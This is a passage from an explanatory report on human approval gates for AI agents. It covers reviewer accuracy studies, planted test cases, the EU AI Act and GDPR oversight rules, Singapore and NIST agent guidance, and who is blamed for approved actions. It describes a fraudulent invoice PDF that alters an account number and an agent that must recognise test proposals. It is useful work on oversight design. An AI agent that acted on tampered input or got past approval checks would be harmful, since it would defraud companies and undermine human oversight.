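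Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't refute the fatigue explanation, but it suggests that cutting the number of prompts won't by itself make people read the remaining ones more critically. The people who decided on every action did far better than Anthropic's testers, possibly because they read plain descriptions and more than a third of the actions they saw were questionable.

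People seem to review better when they spend more time, but it's hard to tell which causes which. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect. In the ledger study, people with the ledger decided faster and approved fewer harmful requests than people with the log. Making people wait before they can click "approve" is therefore a poor substitute for a clearer screen.

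Planted test cases are the only item in the table that also measures how well the company's own reviewers are doing. They may improve performance too. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their first three solutions had failed, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Participants didn't check more often, but their checks were better aimed. Practice could explain part of the gain. The effect of seeing a single failure may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people faced the second situation, so this is at most weak evidence that tests should be regular.

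A company could occasionally test the manager with a false invoice that has a changed account number. As in Anthropic's test, approving it should have no effect, so the executor has to recognise the proposal as a test and refuse to carry it out. The audit trail should also label it as a test, or an auditor might mistake it for attempted fraud. Afterwards, the company should tell the manager whether she caught it and which detail was wrong.

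A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 false invoices in a test, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate is about 51% to 91%. That is enough to show that she isn't approving everything, but not that she is better than another reviewer who caught 13.

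## What do the law and official guidance require, and who answers for an approved action?

Suppose the finance manager approves invoice 1187 and the 4,800 euros goes to a fraudster. Few laws mention AI agents by name, so who answers for the loss depends mostly on broader rules on AI systems, personal data, contracts and payments.

### Which agents are high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act (2024) is the EU's general law on AI. Its main duties on logging and human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, or because its intended purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III. The annex names particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement,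 migration, and justice and elections.

Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so the accounts agent is probably not high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list covers software that scores people's personal credit, but it also leaves out software that assesses only companies' creditworthiness. The draft, published for consultation on 19 May 2026, isn't binding.

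Adding an approval gate doesn't take a system off the high-risk list, because the gate doesn't change what the system is for. A provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed, and puts it on the market) can claim an exemption if the system does only a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicates, or only prepares material for a later assessment. But the exemption doesn't cover a system that recommends a decision on an individual case or profiles people. An agent that recommends which job applicants to reject therefore stays high-risk even if a manager approves every rejection. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the high-risk classification either, since the draft treats linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together.

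Many agents are advertised as suitable for almost anything. The European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of such an agent's intended purpose unless the provider consistently excludes them. A customer can also take on a provider's duties by changing the agent's purpose. An accounts department may do this if it has its invoice agent rank applicants for a clerk's job.

An AI system that scored the finance manager's approvals for her appraisal could be high-risk under Annex III, even though the payment agent falls outside it, because the employment uses listed there include evaluating workers' performance.

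According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed these duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. Most companies therefore have no finished standard for checking their logs or approval screens.

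### What the Act requires of logs and overseers

Under the rule reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after its sale, and monitor its operation in use.

Article 12 lists the fields a log must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that find a face in a crowd. Their logs must at least show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The article doesn't expressly require a record of the human checker for any other system. It also doesn't require hash chains or outside witnesses, so a log could contain every listed field and still be easy to alter.

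The rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias)
- interpret the output correctly
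- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

The rule doesn't require a person to approve each action in advance. For some systems, monitoring with a working stop button might be enough, although stopping the system would come too late for an irreversible payment. The wording on automation bias is also rather weak. A warning on the approval screen could make the manager aware of the bias, but she might still approve everything.

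For remote biometric identification, Article 14 comes much closer to maker and checker control. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people with the necessary authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which include some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

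The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the company that uses a high-risk system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think the system puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. It must also tell people when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them.

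Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Providers have the same minimum, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the text. If the accounts agent were high-risk and paid invoice 1187 in September, the company could meet this minimum and still have deleted the log before the auditor arrived in April. However, the period must also suit the system's purpose, and accounting rules may require a longer one.

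An organisation chart doesn't show that anyone is overseeing the system. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls for evidence of a named reviewer, her authority, what triggers her intervention, how she escalates a problem and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The approval gate can produce much of this evidence as a by-product, but somebody still has to write down the manager's authority and the escalation route.

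### When a human step is too thin to count

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

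Article 22 protects people, not companies, so it wouldn't normally apply to invoice 1187. It could apply if the supplier were a sole trader and the agent automatically ended her contract. The company might argue that a person had clicked "approve", and the question would then be whether that person really made the decision.

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. But the German court had found that banks refused loans to consumers with low scores in almost all cases. The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

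The court was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then have no duty to explain how it had reached the score, and the bank couldn't explain a calculation it hadn't made. By the same reasoning, a company that sells an agent's recommendations might be making the decisions even though its customer has an approval button.

The result in SCHUFA rests on a factual finding about how lenders used the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If an agent recommends ending 100 freelancers' contracts and a manager follows 99 of the recommendations, that looks like the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA, but the approval rate alone can't show whether she assessed each one. The judgment also concerned a score passed between two companies, and it sets no minimum standard for a reviewer inside one company.

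Guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018 come closer to setting one. Under these guidelines, a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person responsible for it must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A manager's review would probably fail this test if she saw only the agent's conclusion, however long she spent on it.

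The UK put a similar idea into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act doesn't set a minimum reading time or a maximum approval rate. It allows more kinds of solely automated decision than the old rule did, provided that people can get information, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

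The EU may amend Article 22, as the European Commission has proposed in a package to simplify digital law. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, found that a Council compromise appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on the package on 21 October. The position is not yet law, so companies still have to follow the existing article.

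### Guidance written for agents

Singapore has published some of the most detailed official guidance on agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, describes the framework, launched on 22 January, as the first of its kind. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they build or buy them.

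Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's access in advance and choose checkpoints where a person must approve its work. It suggests checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments, and for unusual behaviour. Approval requests should be short enough for people to understand, and organisations should regularly audit whether their human oversight works. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person, department or supervising agent that answers for it. Its logs should cover important events such as financial transactions. For invoice 1187, the framework therefore supports the manager's approval and separate log entries for the clerk, the agent and the manager.

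On 20 May, Singapore's IMDA added new practices and case studies to its agentic AI framework, including material on automation bias and agents from outside suppliers, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that more than 60 organisations had given feedback. The French, British and Spanish data-protection authorities have also published material on agents.

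In the United States, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation in February 2026. The centre proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to agents, and asked how to give an agent only the access it needs and how to trace its actions back to a human authorisation. The paper doesn't specify which actions need approval or require a particular log format. It is useful to an accounts department mostly for its questions. For example, if a log can't connect the executor's payment to the manager's verified login, the department can't use it to trace the payment back to a human authorisation.

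### Who is bound by what an agent does?

The usual starting point in commercial law is that a company is responsible for the software it uses. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA, 1999) is a model law that every US state except New York has adopted. It calls a program that acts without a person's review an "electronic agent", but this doesn't make the program a legal agent with its own duties. Under the official commentary, the program is a tool and its user is responsible for the results. The drafters also considered future software that might learn and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

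Under section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. An approval gate can stop an order from going out, but once the agent has placed it, the fact that no manager saw or approved it isn't by itself a defence against the seller.

Section 10 gives companies a commercial reason to let customers correct errors. Suppose a customer wants 10 printers but types "100", and the shop's agent accepts the order without giving her a chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She can avoid the order if she promptly tells the shop, takes reasonable steps to return the printers and hasn't benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms. If the agent had shown "100 printers" with an edit button before she confirmed, she would have to rely on other law, such as the law of mistake.

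This protection covers a person's mistake in dealing with someone else's agent, so it doesn't help a company whose own agent orders 100 printers by mistake. Section 10 has a separate rule for errors in transmission when both sides have agreed on a security procedure. If an order for 10 arrives as 100, and the seller skipped an agreed check that would have caught the change, a buyer who followed the procedure can avoid the order.

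*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known case about a chatbot's promise. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death when the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, which contradicted another page on the airline's website. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The British Columbia tribunal considered this equivalent to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, awarding C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

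The case is a limited precedent because a small-claims tribunal decided it and other courts don't have to follow it. The ground was also negligent misrepresentation, and the chatbot only gave wrong information; it didn't move money or sign anything. Still, it would be odd if a company had to answer for wrong information from its software but not for a payment the software made.

California has gone further and, since January 2026, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that they aren't liable because the AI caused the harm autonomously. A developer can still raise other defences, such as that its model didn't cause the loss or that somebody else was at fault.

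The law is much less settled on when a developer must pay for a customer's loss. Their contract often limits the developer's liability. The AI LEAD Act, a US bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under product-liability rules, for example for defective design or failure to warn, but it has not become law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software in products sold from 9 December 2026, but only for harm to people, such as injury, damage to private property or loss of data. A company that lost 4,800 euros couldn't use it to recover the money.

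### Should the approver take the blame?

These rules mostly settle what the company owes to outsiders. Inside the company, people may still blame the manager who clicked "approve".

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with a situation they had little practice in handling because of automation, but much of the public discussion focused on their errors.

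In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect. Requiring oversight can then make matters worse, because it gives an agency a reason to adopt a faulty system and somebody else to blame. Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that the proposed form of oversight works, and to submit this justification for public review.

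Defenders of named approvers can accept much of this. They would agree that a nominal reviewer is a bad way to assign responsibility, but say it is worse to have nobody who can refuse an action or explain it afterwards. In their view, the approver can fairly answer for a decision if she had enough time, the relevant information and real power to say no. Article 26 sets similar conditions when it refers to competence, authority and support.

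Suppose a fraudster's PDF changes the account number on invoice 1187. The manager approves the payment in each of two companies:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| What she saw | The amount and the agent's tick beside "account verified" | The new account number beside the old one, with a warning that they differed |
| Her workload | 200 requests that day and a target of one minute each | 20 requests and no target |
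| Her power to refuse | Her boss complained when she delayed payments | She could stop any payment and phone the supplier |
| Entry in a basic log | "Approved by finance manager, 14:02" | "Approved by finance manager, 14:02" |

Both companies are in much the same position towards outsiders. Each generally still owes the real supplier 4,800 euros. Under EU payment law, a bank that paid the account number it received has normally executed the order correctly. It must still try to help recover the money, and it may be liable if it did not carry out a required check of the payee's name. Each company can pursue the fraudster if it can find him. Employment law in many countries limits what a company can recover from an employee for an ordinary mistake, but she could still lose her job.

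Elish's description fits Company A well. The manager had no practical way to notice the fraud, so most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the screen, set the target and let an account number from a PDF go unchecked. In Company B, it is fair to ask the manager why she ignored the warning. The two approvals look the same in a basic log, which might strengthen an unfair case against the manager in Company A because it records her click but not the conditions in which she made it.

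Green's objection still partly applies to Company B. Even attentive reviewers with a good display miss some harmful requests, so the manager's signature doesn't prove that it was safe to let the agent take bank details from an invoice. The records should also name the person who approved that arrangement, and that person should answer for it. The manager should answer for taking reasonable care over this payment, but not for whether the whole system works.

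The law leaves companies a lot of freedom in how they show any of this. The following table matches the main duties to evidence that a company could keep. Some of them wouldn't apply to invoice 1187:

| Duty or guidance | Record or gate that could evidence it | What would remain unproved |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12: automatic logging | Entries written by the approval service and the executor | That no action is missing from the log |
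| AI Act, Article 14: effective oversight | An approval gate, a tested stop button and results from planted test cases | That the reviewer would catch the next error |
| AI Act, Article 14: two people verify a biometric match | Two decisions under different verified logins | That each person judged independently |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26: logs kept for at least six months | Retention settings and dated entries from the whole period | That the entries were true when the software wrote them |
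| AI Act, Article 26: competent overseers with authority and support | Training records, written authority and daily workload figures | That she had enough time for this particular decision |
| GDPR, Article 22, and the UK's "meaningful human involvement" | The information she saw, her reasons and the recommendations she overturned | How much the agent's recommendation influenced her |
| Singapore's framework: checkpoints and regular audits of oversight | The list of actions that need approval, with dated audit results | That the list covers a risk nobody has thought of |
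| NIST's question: can the company trace an action to a human authorisation? | A signed link between the agent's identity, the approval and the payment | That the person understood what she authorised |
| UETA, section 10: a chance to correct an error | A copy of the confirmation page, with its edit button, and the customer's response | That the customer read it |
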